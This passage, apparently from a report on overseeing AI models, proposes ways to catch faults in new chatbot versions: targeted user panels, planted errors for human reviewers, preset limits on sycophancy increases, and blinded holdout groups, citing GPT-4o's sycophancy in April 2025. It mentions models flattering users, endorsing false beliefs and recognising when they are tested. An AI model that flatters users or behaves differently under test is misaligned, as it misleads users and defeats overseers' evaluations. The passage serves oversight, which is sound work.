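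Records of ordinary use are valuable because they show how a model behaves when it isn't being tested. The people who complained about GPT-4o were describing its behaviour with real users. Their reports were hard to measure, but unlike the results of a staged test, they couldn't have been wrong because the model had recognised that it was being tested.

### Making impressions useful

Companies can learn more from people's impressions by asking about a specific fault. Before a release, experts and ordinary users can take the earlier protocol's forced-choice test, which needs about 80 independent answers to detect a d′ of 0.5. Testers should also include an open-ended question about anything that seems wrong, because the next serious fault may not be sycophancy. If several people report a similar concern, testers can write a specific question about it and ask a new panel.

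OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Volunteers are probably more alert than average users, so they are good at finding faults, but their reports are a poor measure of how many customers would notice the same faults.

Organisations that rely on overseers should plant known errors in the overseers' normal work, as the section on experts described, and keep them about as rare as real errors. For a system under Article 14, a deployer could do this again whenever the provider changes the model, since a reviewer who knows the old model's typical mistakes may miss the new model's.

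Before a company sees how much users like a new version, it should set the largest increase in a fault that it will accept. OpenAI had no such limit for sycophancy in April 2025, so it had to weigh an unmeasured fault against measured approval after seeing the results. A company might decide, for example, that a new version may endorse false beliefs at most two percentage points more often than the current one, however much users like it. It also needs an overall limit that stays the same from one release to the next. Otherwise five updates that each add two points would all pass, and the fifth would endorse false beliefs ten points more often than the original.

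The most useful addition to a complaint system is a group of users who stay on the old version for a few weeks without knowing it. Suppose the company asks 10,000 randomly chosen users of each version whether the chatbot has recently got worse, and 6% of those with the new version say yes, compared with 5% of those with the old one. Most of these complaints are false alarms, but chance would hardly ever produce a gap that large, and rumours and the news can't explain it because they affect both groups. Each complaint should include the version, the settings and, if the user agrees, the conversation, so that engineers can try to reproduce the problem. Flattery may produce no extra complaints, or even fewer, so to catch it the company also has to draw a random sample of conversations from both groups, with the users' consent, and count how often each version agrees with something false.
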